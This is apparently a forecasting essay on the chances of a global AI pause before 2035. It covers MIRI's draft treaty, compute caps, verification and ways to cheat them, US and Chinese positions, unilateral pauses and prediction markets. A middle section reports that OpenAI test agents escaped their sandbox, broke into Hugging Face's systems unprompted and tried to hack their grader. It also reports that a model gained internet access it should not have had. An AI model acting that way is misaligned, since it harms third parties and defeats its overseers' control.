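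For a global AI pause, 10% is a better starting point than 54% or 34%, because most of the measures behind those higher figures did not stop the leading developers from improving a technology they valued. Classifying one case differently could halve the 10% figure or raise it by more than half. The figure is also conditional on a serious attempt at a pause, so a forecaster who thought an attempt was only 50% likely would start from 5%.

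Both figures describe a typical valuable, fast-moving technology. They don't account for anything specific to AI, such as how easily inspectors could detect a secret training run or what Washington and Beijing want, so AI may be much harder or easier to halt than they suggest.

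## Whether an AI pause could be verified and enforced

What inspectors would have to look for partly determines whether the 10% starting point should go up or down for AI. The possible targets range from factories that satellites can photograph to ideas in a researcher's head.

### What inspectors would have to find

A pause would be easiest to monitor at chip factories. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised AI chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft of November 2025, describes how few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory used with AI chips. Inspectors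 at these companies' plants could count nearly all new chips, although China is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

Chips that have left the factory are harder to count, especially in small groups. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. But sixteen chips fit in two servers, which could be in any office building.

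The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run that MIRI's draft would normally allow. MIRI measures clusters in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and assumes the chips run at half their top speed.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find | When MIRI expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|
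| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard | Year 2 |

Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, though power use and network traffic offer clues. With the methods of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running one did, so inspectors could install slow cables to hinder training while letting a data centre keep running old models. For firmer proof, they could work on site, or rerun some of the operator's declared computations to check that the results match. Chips that report on their own use would be less intrusive, but MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to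 five years to develop ones that a government could not secretly tamper with.

Research that needs little hardware is the hardest to detect, because a better training method may start with a few people and an ordinary computer. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, and intelligence agencies could keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

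### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

MIRI's draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. This limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need permission, and smaller ones do not. Companies could keep running their existing models but could add only 10²³ operations of training to each. MIRI chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

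To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

MIRI's proposal would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a registered facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to register these groups and would update the list every 90 days. The 120-day deadline is too optimistic by MIRI's own timetable, which doesn't reach the smallest clusters until the second year. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI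 suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

The limits on research would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work across scattered computers, and more efficient chips. Work on narrow AI, such as software for medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, monitor their workplaces and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

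The rules for surprise inspections have a serious flaw. A suspected site must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agrees unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own soil. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. Yet any one member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may, as a last resort, sabotage it or destroy its chips by military force without the unanimous agreement that an inspection requires. The council reviews the decision afterwards.

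Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could also stop them from renting chips over the internet. This penalty would be strong while so few companies make the chips, but weak against China, which could make its own.

### Two earlier designs

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a cap at 10²⁴ operations before MIRI's draft did, with regulation of anything above 10²¹. Governments would report their own large stocks of chips, review the cap every year, and negotiate later over inspections and an enforcement agency.

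The treaty is now mainly of historical interest, because it would ban using models above the cap as well as building them, and by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 of these models, many of them free to download. MIRI's draft lets people keep using them, which makes it much easier to accept. But MIRI also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in 2025 could achieve what would have taken about nine times as many in 2023, so keeping the cap at 10²⁴ made it much looser.

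*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes mechanisms for a pause, which it calls a "pause button", rather than a treaty. The plan would build some of the limits into the chips, which could stop working after a set number of operations or if the owner didn't renew a licence. A worldwide registry would track chips and their buyers, while governments controlled exports and production. An expert panel would revise the cap as algorithms improved.

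Hardware limits would reduce the need for inspectors, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require new hardware. The limits also would not affect the millions of chips already in use unless somebody modified those chips. A pause that began in the next year or two would have to rely on people in data centres, as MIRI's draft does.

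### How a pause would end

Governments may hesitate to start a pause if they can't see how it would end. Finke examined treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke's paper, presented in July 2026, recommends a cap with an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments accepted the conditions, the cap would rise in steps as developers met them. If governments could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

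The other ways to decide when a pause ends all have drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to verify but might arrive before AI is any safer, and companies that expected the pause to lapse could spend it preparing for a bigger race. Governments could wait for a long period without AI accidents, but then anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it and might not sign an agreement that let it make the final decision.

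MIRI's draft has no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Either superpower seems very unlikely to do that. The notice period would at least keep a departing member bound past this forecast's six-month minimum, while Finke's four-month notice period might not.

Another worry is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in other fields and found none. Raising the cap in steps would reduce any such danger, as would MIRI's proposed ban on designing better chips.

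### Whether cheating would work

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claims that compliance with a pause cannot be verified. That is nearly true of research, because nobody has a reliable way to check that a dozen people are not working on a better algorithm. It is much less true of large training runs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that governments can probably see a lot of each other's AI projects while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, though they warn that this could change. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett who opposes an indefinite pause.)

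Hidden facilities are a real problem under a cap as low as MIRI's. MIRI thinks large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but it estimates that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who hid 1,000 of those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

A higher cap would be far easier to enforce. If governments set it at 10²⁶, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it, and one of 10,000 chips would need about four months. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest data centres, which they can already find. This cap would count as a global AI pause if it stopped runs that companies would otherwise start. MIRI needs a lower cap because it has the much more ambitious goal of preventing superintelligence for decades.

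Inspections could also reveal too much, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in older arms talks, because the same data centre may hold trade secrets and military work. MIRI's draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Measuring electricity and network traffic from outside might be enough for some of these sites, much as a sensor at a factory exit helped to verify the INF Treaty. But a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run within days, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals need closer monitoring when cheating can succeed quickly.

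Better algorithms are a more fundamental problem because they reduce the hardware a cheater needs. MIRI's two main thresholds are 100 times apart. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the time until a run below the lower threshold can match today's run at the upper one is:

t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

After that, a developer could train such a model without asking permission. Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds and the 16-chip limit at the same pace, but the chip limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers.

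This is why MIRI wants limits on research, even though they would be the hardest part of its agreement to enforce. A cap on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers test many ideas on large clusters. But progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

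A developer can also save a lot of computation through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers rather than developing the same abilities from scratch. This would still be possible during a pause that left existing chatbots available. Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, so it would do little to help a cheater move beyond the best existing models. But it could bring more countries close to the frontier, which would increase the number of countries to monitor.

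MIRI's draft is out of date in one respect. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so verifying a pause that began today would probably also require checking what existing models were being used for. MIRI says that is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

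These problems grow with time, but a global AI pause has to last only six months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 1.7 in six months, which would weaken a cap but not make it pointless.

### Matthew Barnett's argument about hardware costs

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that cheaper hardware would eventually defeat any ban. Suppose a ban makes computing hardware ten times as expensive, but its price then keeps halving every *H* years, as it did before. The price returns to its old level after *t* years, when:

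10 × 2^(−t/H) = 1, so t = H × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32H

Barnett wrote that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two years, the effect of the ban is gone in 6.6 years, and if it halves every three, in 10 years. Better algorithms would shorten this a lot. Barnett concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

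Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, even after allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing, which supports the premise. But they also found that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s, so the longer end of Barnett's range may be closer to the truth.

A reader of Barnett's essay pointed out a bigger weakness, which is that a ban would itself slow the fall in chip prices. Chips get cheaper because high profits lead companies to spend heavily on improving them, and a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would destroy much of the market. If prices took twice as long to halve, the ban's effect would last 13 to 20 years instead of 7 to 10. MIRI's draft would slow the fall further by prohibiting research on more efficient chips.

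A ban also can't rely on high prices to deter governments. Barnett estimated that a run of 10²⁴ operations cost about $1 million in 2023. At ten times the price, it would cost $10 million, which no government would find expensive. A ban has to stop a rival state from secretly gathering enough chips in one place, and that depends on registration and inspections.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that a pause could last for generations, but it is weak evidence about whether one will start before 2035. At Barnett's rates, hardware would become only 11% to 16% cheaper during a six-month pause.

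### How AI compares with nuclear and biological weapons

Four conditions from the earlier checklist concern verification and enforcement. The table applies them to a cap on large training runs, because limits on research would meet them much less well.

| Condition | A cap on large AI training runs | Compared with nuclear weapons | Compared with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Good for now: two leading states and a handful of chip suppliers | About the same | Easier |
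| Cheap verification | Mixed: large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to check without exposing secrets | Harder | Easier |
| Clear line | Mixed: a number of operations is precise but soon goes out of date | Harder | Easier |
| Penalties for outsiders | Good against most countries, which cannot make advanced chips; weak against China | Easier for now | Easier |

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, mainly because the computation needed for a given AI model falls every year, while a bomb needs roughly as much uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago. Nuclear inspection is also long established. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. No agency does anything comparable for data centres.

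A ban on biological weapons is even harder to verify, as the Soviet Union's hidden laboratories showed. A frontier training run is much harder to hide than a biology laboratory because it needs a building full of rare chips and its own power lines. But research on algorithms needs so little equipment that detecting it would be about as hard as detecting a secret biology laboratory.

The verification problem is therefore a weak reason to lower the 10% estimate for a six-month pause, though it strongly supports a lower figure for a ban meant to last decades. Rival governments have signed agreements that were harder to check, including the Biological Weapons Convention. They could also meet the working definition with a high cap and domestic penalties, without allowing foreign inspectors into data centres.

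## Where governments and AI companies stand on a pause

Rivals could probably monitor a short pause well enough to agree to one, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed one. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began asking for slower development, and both governments began talking about keeping AI under human control. Very little of this has become law, and the most prominent company leader calling for a slower pace opposes a halt.

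### From a halt to a slower pace

An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not ask for a pause or any other specific policy.

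In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most influential researchers.

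On a loose reading of the coding scheme, the 2025 statement began a serious attempt at a ban because leading researchers adopted it. The 2024 warning about mirror life qualifies for the same reason. Several of the scientists behind that warning gave up work they had hoped to do, as Paul Berg had in 1972, but the companies with the largest training runs carried on after the 2025 statement.

Anthropic seemed to change course in June 2026, when it published a report on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn took the report as a call for a worldwide pause and complained that it did not specify what would end one. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, Marcus thought the company only wanted people to discuss a pause as an option and was unlikely ever to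 pause. Marcus was closer to the truth, judging by what Anthropic's chief executive wrote later that year.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. This request was much more modest than the one in 2023, because the employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but left open when they should do it.

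### The incidents behind the change of mood

That summer, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

The AI agents' break-in hurt no one and did little damage. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in November that the break-in had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

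The incident mattered politically because it reached people who had never followed AI safety. Jasmine Sun writes in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the public had already turned against data centres and the companies that build them, and that this anger then merged with fear of uncontrolled agents. Senator Bernie Sanders had taken up the cause on the left, and on the right Tucker Carlson interviewed Nate Soares, who campaigns against superintelligence.

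Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, then resigned because Coxon believed the industry was disregarding the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Amodei's essay came out days later, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October with its frontier training cut off from the live internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This was its second halt in about a month, after a partial one in August. A leading company can evidently stop its most valuable work at short notice. But this halt lasted only eleven days, and a global AI pause requires six months. OpenAI also decided alone when to end it.

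Past shocks seemed to help most when diplomats were already negotiating over the problem. Nobody was negotiating over a halt to AI in the summer of 2026, so there was no draft treaty for the Hugging Face incident to speed up.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

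Amodei ruled out a halt in the essay, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also dismissed the 2023 proposal for a pause, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

Other company leaders quickly backed the call. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, these endorsements might slow product releases but not training.

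Some critics doubted the leaders' motives. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the companies may want to pre-empt regulation as pressure for it grows in Congress and the states. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere, since a company can reasonably want a rule that slows everyone while refusing to slow down alone.

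The first result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia released on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It is voluntary for now (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it does not limit training.

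In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

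In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

A waiting period of this kind would delay some training runs without forbidding any, so it would not be a global AI pause even if China adopted it too. A limit on how fast training runs may grow would come much closer, and it would count as a cap if both countries enforced it for six months and it prevented runs that companies would otherwise have started.

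Companies and governments would also need a way to measure the pace of AI progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz reported that in November OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text during training, and proposed that all companies share such figures to measure the pace. These figures might show whether progress had slowed, but companies would have to trust each other's numbers.

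### Trump, Congress and voters

Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the White House event for the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He also described the technology as almost completely good but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (as quoted in The Daily Jagran, 2026). Taken literally, the US policy rules out a global AI pause.

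Trump has changed course on AI before. Over the summer, his administration went from leaving companies alone to limiting the release of some models because they were good at hacking, according to Free Beacon. Having accepted limits on releasing models, he might accept limits on training them after a worse incident.

Several members of Congress want to go much further. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain precursor traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are also promoting a bill to ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States.

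Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three milder proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it could do the most of the three to create the American part of a global pause. None of these bills had become law by early December, and an American law could not bind Chinese companies in China.

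Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide many votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

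In the October 2026 poll mentioned earlier, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But people can say that without accepting any of the drawbacks of slowing it down, and the pollsters did not ask whether they would support a halt agreed with China. Past polls have also been a poor guide to what governments would do. In July 1961 Americans favoured nuclear testing by two to one, and two years later the Senate easily approved a partial ban.

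A formal treaty would be even harder to pass than a law, because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" for this reason in Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Harris expects a deal only after an AI disaster that kills many people, when Trump would negotiate directly with Xi Jinping. A president could plausibly get around the Senate this way, and matching orders would satisfy the working definition. Harris's forecast is less convincing, because past disasters were followed by failed bans almost as often as by successful ones.

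### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders speak more favorably of international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", as Global Times (2026) reported. In July, Xi had said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It argued that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and its abilities rise very rapidly, could even threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk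 to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

That essay makes *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) partly out of date. Chan wrote in September that the danger to humanity was not central to Chinese policy. But Chan's explanation of why Beijing would resist a slowdown still applies. Chinese companies have less computing power and are further from automating their own research, so they believe the moment when AI might escape control is far off. They are also behind and want to go faster.

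China has reason to suspect that a slowdown would keep it behind. After Amodei's first essay, Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reading was plausible, since Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead in AI. The November essay called for talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

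American policy has strengthened the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States offered to give up its nuclear advantage only at the end of the process, and it has not offered to give up its lead in AI at any stage.

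A pause that froze the United States and China at their current levels would leave China second. Beijing might still accept one if it feared a runaway American system more than it wanted to catch up, or if the deal also eased the chip controls. Calls for human control of AI don't show whether it would accept a pause, because a government can make them while building more powerful systems every year.

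### What the summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". There were no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News.

By the November meeting, the two governments had only agreed in principle to explore a channel for notifying each other about serious AI risks and incidents, and what it would cover and how it would work were still unclear, according to The Straits Times.

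The other November result concerns military decisions. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Global Times account of the meeting mentions Xi's general call for human control but no such commitment. The understanding would extend the two countries' November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. AsiaOne reported that Bessent also said American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

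None of these agreements limits training, but they may still be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for nearly five years, while the United States and China have not started talks on an AI halt.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade appears to be their main unfinished business, since they still have to settle tariff cuts and decide what happens to a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If they go beyond the incident channel on AI, an agreement to discuss limits on training would be useful evidence for a forecaster, but another statement about human control would add little.

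### Would a unilateral pause bring rivals to join?

People who want a global AI pause disagree about whether a worried company should stop before its rivals do. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, opposed this in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a strategy in which worried companies and countries would stop even if their rivals continued, and worried employees would resign.

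Alexander supports a negotiated pause, as the earlier dialogue in Astral Codex Ten shows, but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, Alexander would want the most careful companies to be ahead, so that they could use their lead to make powerful AI safe before others caught up. A careful company that stopped on its own would lose its lead, and its less careful rivals would have no reason to stop too. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects much of the argument and thinks resignations and public warnings obviously work. But Mowshowitz accepts that the world may well have to manage without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

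In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. He proposes that a frontier company announce a halt to its largest training runs, and perhaps to smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. The company would define the halt to suit its own teams and move staff to safety research and products. It would resume training if the halt did not lead others to pause.

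A company could instead promise to stop once its rivals did, which looks safer because it gives nothing up in advance. Irving doubts that this is easier to achieve. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions and intentions, which companies seldom do. A halt that has already begun is much easier for rivals to see.

Alexander and Irving therefore disagree about how rivals would respond. Alexander expects them to use the time to catch up, while Irving thinks some might stop if they could see that a competitor had. Past cases give each view some support. Eisenhower's conditional offer of 1958 led all three nuclear powers to stop testing, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. Nuclear tests were easier to detect than hidden laboratories, so the halt in testing is the better precedent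 for the visible pause Irving describes.

OpenAI halted in September because a model had gained internet access it should not have had, and restarted when it had dealt with the problem. The halt therefore doesn't test either view.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's fallback amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race, because both have the supposed good side build dangerous AI first. Buterin was writing about American companies, but his objection is also relevant to China, whose government is unlikely to treat a race for the sake of safety differently from a race for power.

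If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow somewhat too, even without an agreement, because they learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about seven months behind, or nine if the comparison includes models that American companies have not released. Without American advances, the seven-month gap would be about 13 or 14 months. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, and buy the same training data later at a lower price. The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power.

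ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead or needing a deal with China. This makes an American slowdown somewhat more likely but a deal less urgent. Even if Chinese companies slowed because they had less to copy, they would not be under a binding halt, so the result could be a halt in the United States but no global AI pause.

### After January 2029

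Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, leaving 5.95 years, or about 74% of the 8.07-year window, before 1 January 2035. His opposition is strong evidence about the first quarter of the window but much weaker evidence about the rest, because his successor is unknown and could be more supportive of a pause or even more hostile to one. Xi faces no term limit and could stay in power for the whole period.

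The first two years still matter because, at the median pace of past treaties, talks would have to begin by about the time the next U.S. president takes office. That president could move much faster if Washington and Beijing spend the years until then building a working incident channel and verification methods.

The table distinguishes statements from binding measures. Only the chip rule is legally binding, and it makes agreement harder for now.

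| Signal | For or against a global AI pause | Words or binding act |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | For | Words |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Weakly for; it asks for the means to slow AI | Words |
| Amodei's essays | For a slower pace, against a halt | Words, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's halt, 20 September to 1 October | Weakly for | Voluntary act by one company |
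| White House accord, 29 September | Neutral; it does not limit training | Voluntary promises |
| Trump's Shenzhen speech, 19 November | Against | Words |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | For, in the United States only | Words unless Congress passes it |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Weakly for; they could supply some of the legal powers | Words unless Congress passes them |
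| Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 | Weakly for | A change in who can pass laws, limited by Trump's veto |
| Public unease about the speed of AI | Weakly for | Words |
| Xi's calls for human control and the *Qiushi* essay | Weakly for | Words |
| Global Times' attack on the slowdown proposal | Against | Words |
| Incident channel, September | Weakly for | Agreement between governments, not yet working |
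| Understanding on military decisions, November | Neutral; it concerns the use of AI | Words, as described by Bessent |
| American chip rule, 16 November | Against for now, though chip controls could later help to enforce a pause | Binding act |

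## What forecasters and prediction markets say

None of the published forecasts covers a global AI pause as defined here. The closest is a Manifold question about an enforced moratorium, which traders gave a 23% chance in March 2026. Other questions are about weaker steps by governments. Several are on Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting money. Its *Forecasting AI Futures* page has two questions about treaties between the United States and China, and *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* is about a new international body.

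Selected groups answered similar questions in two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a large survey from mid-2026. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a much smaller one from 2023, when the idea of a pause first became widely known.

| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Date of reading | Chance |
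|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI development (Manifold) | Before 2034 | 9 | 25 March 2026 | 23% |
| United States and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus) | 2035 | 22 | August–October 2025 | 25% |
| United States and China have signed such a treaty (Metaculus) | Before 2035 | 26 | August–October 2025 | 40% |
| New international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 86 | July 2026 | 35% |
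| United States, Britain or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds (Forecasting Research Institute) | By 2030 | Panels of experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 50% |
| United States and China sign a treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs (Aldred) | By 2030 | About 5 or 6 | 2023 | 16% |

All of these figures predate the company leaders' calls for a slower pace in September 2026 and Trump's speech against controls in November. Current figures could be quite different, and it isn't obvious whether they would be higher or lower.

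### Why the moratorium and treaty forecasts don't fit together

At a constant yearly rate, Manifold's 23% becomes about 24% over the 8.07 years to 2035, more than twice the 10% starting point from past bans. Metaculus users gave almost the same probability, 25%, to the two countries being party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Such a treaty should be far easier to reach than a pause because it need not halt anything.

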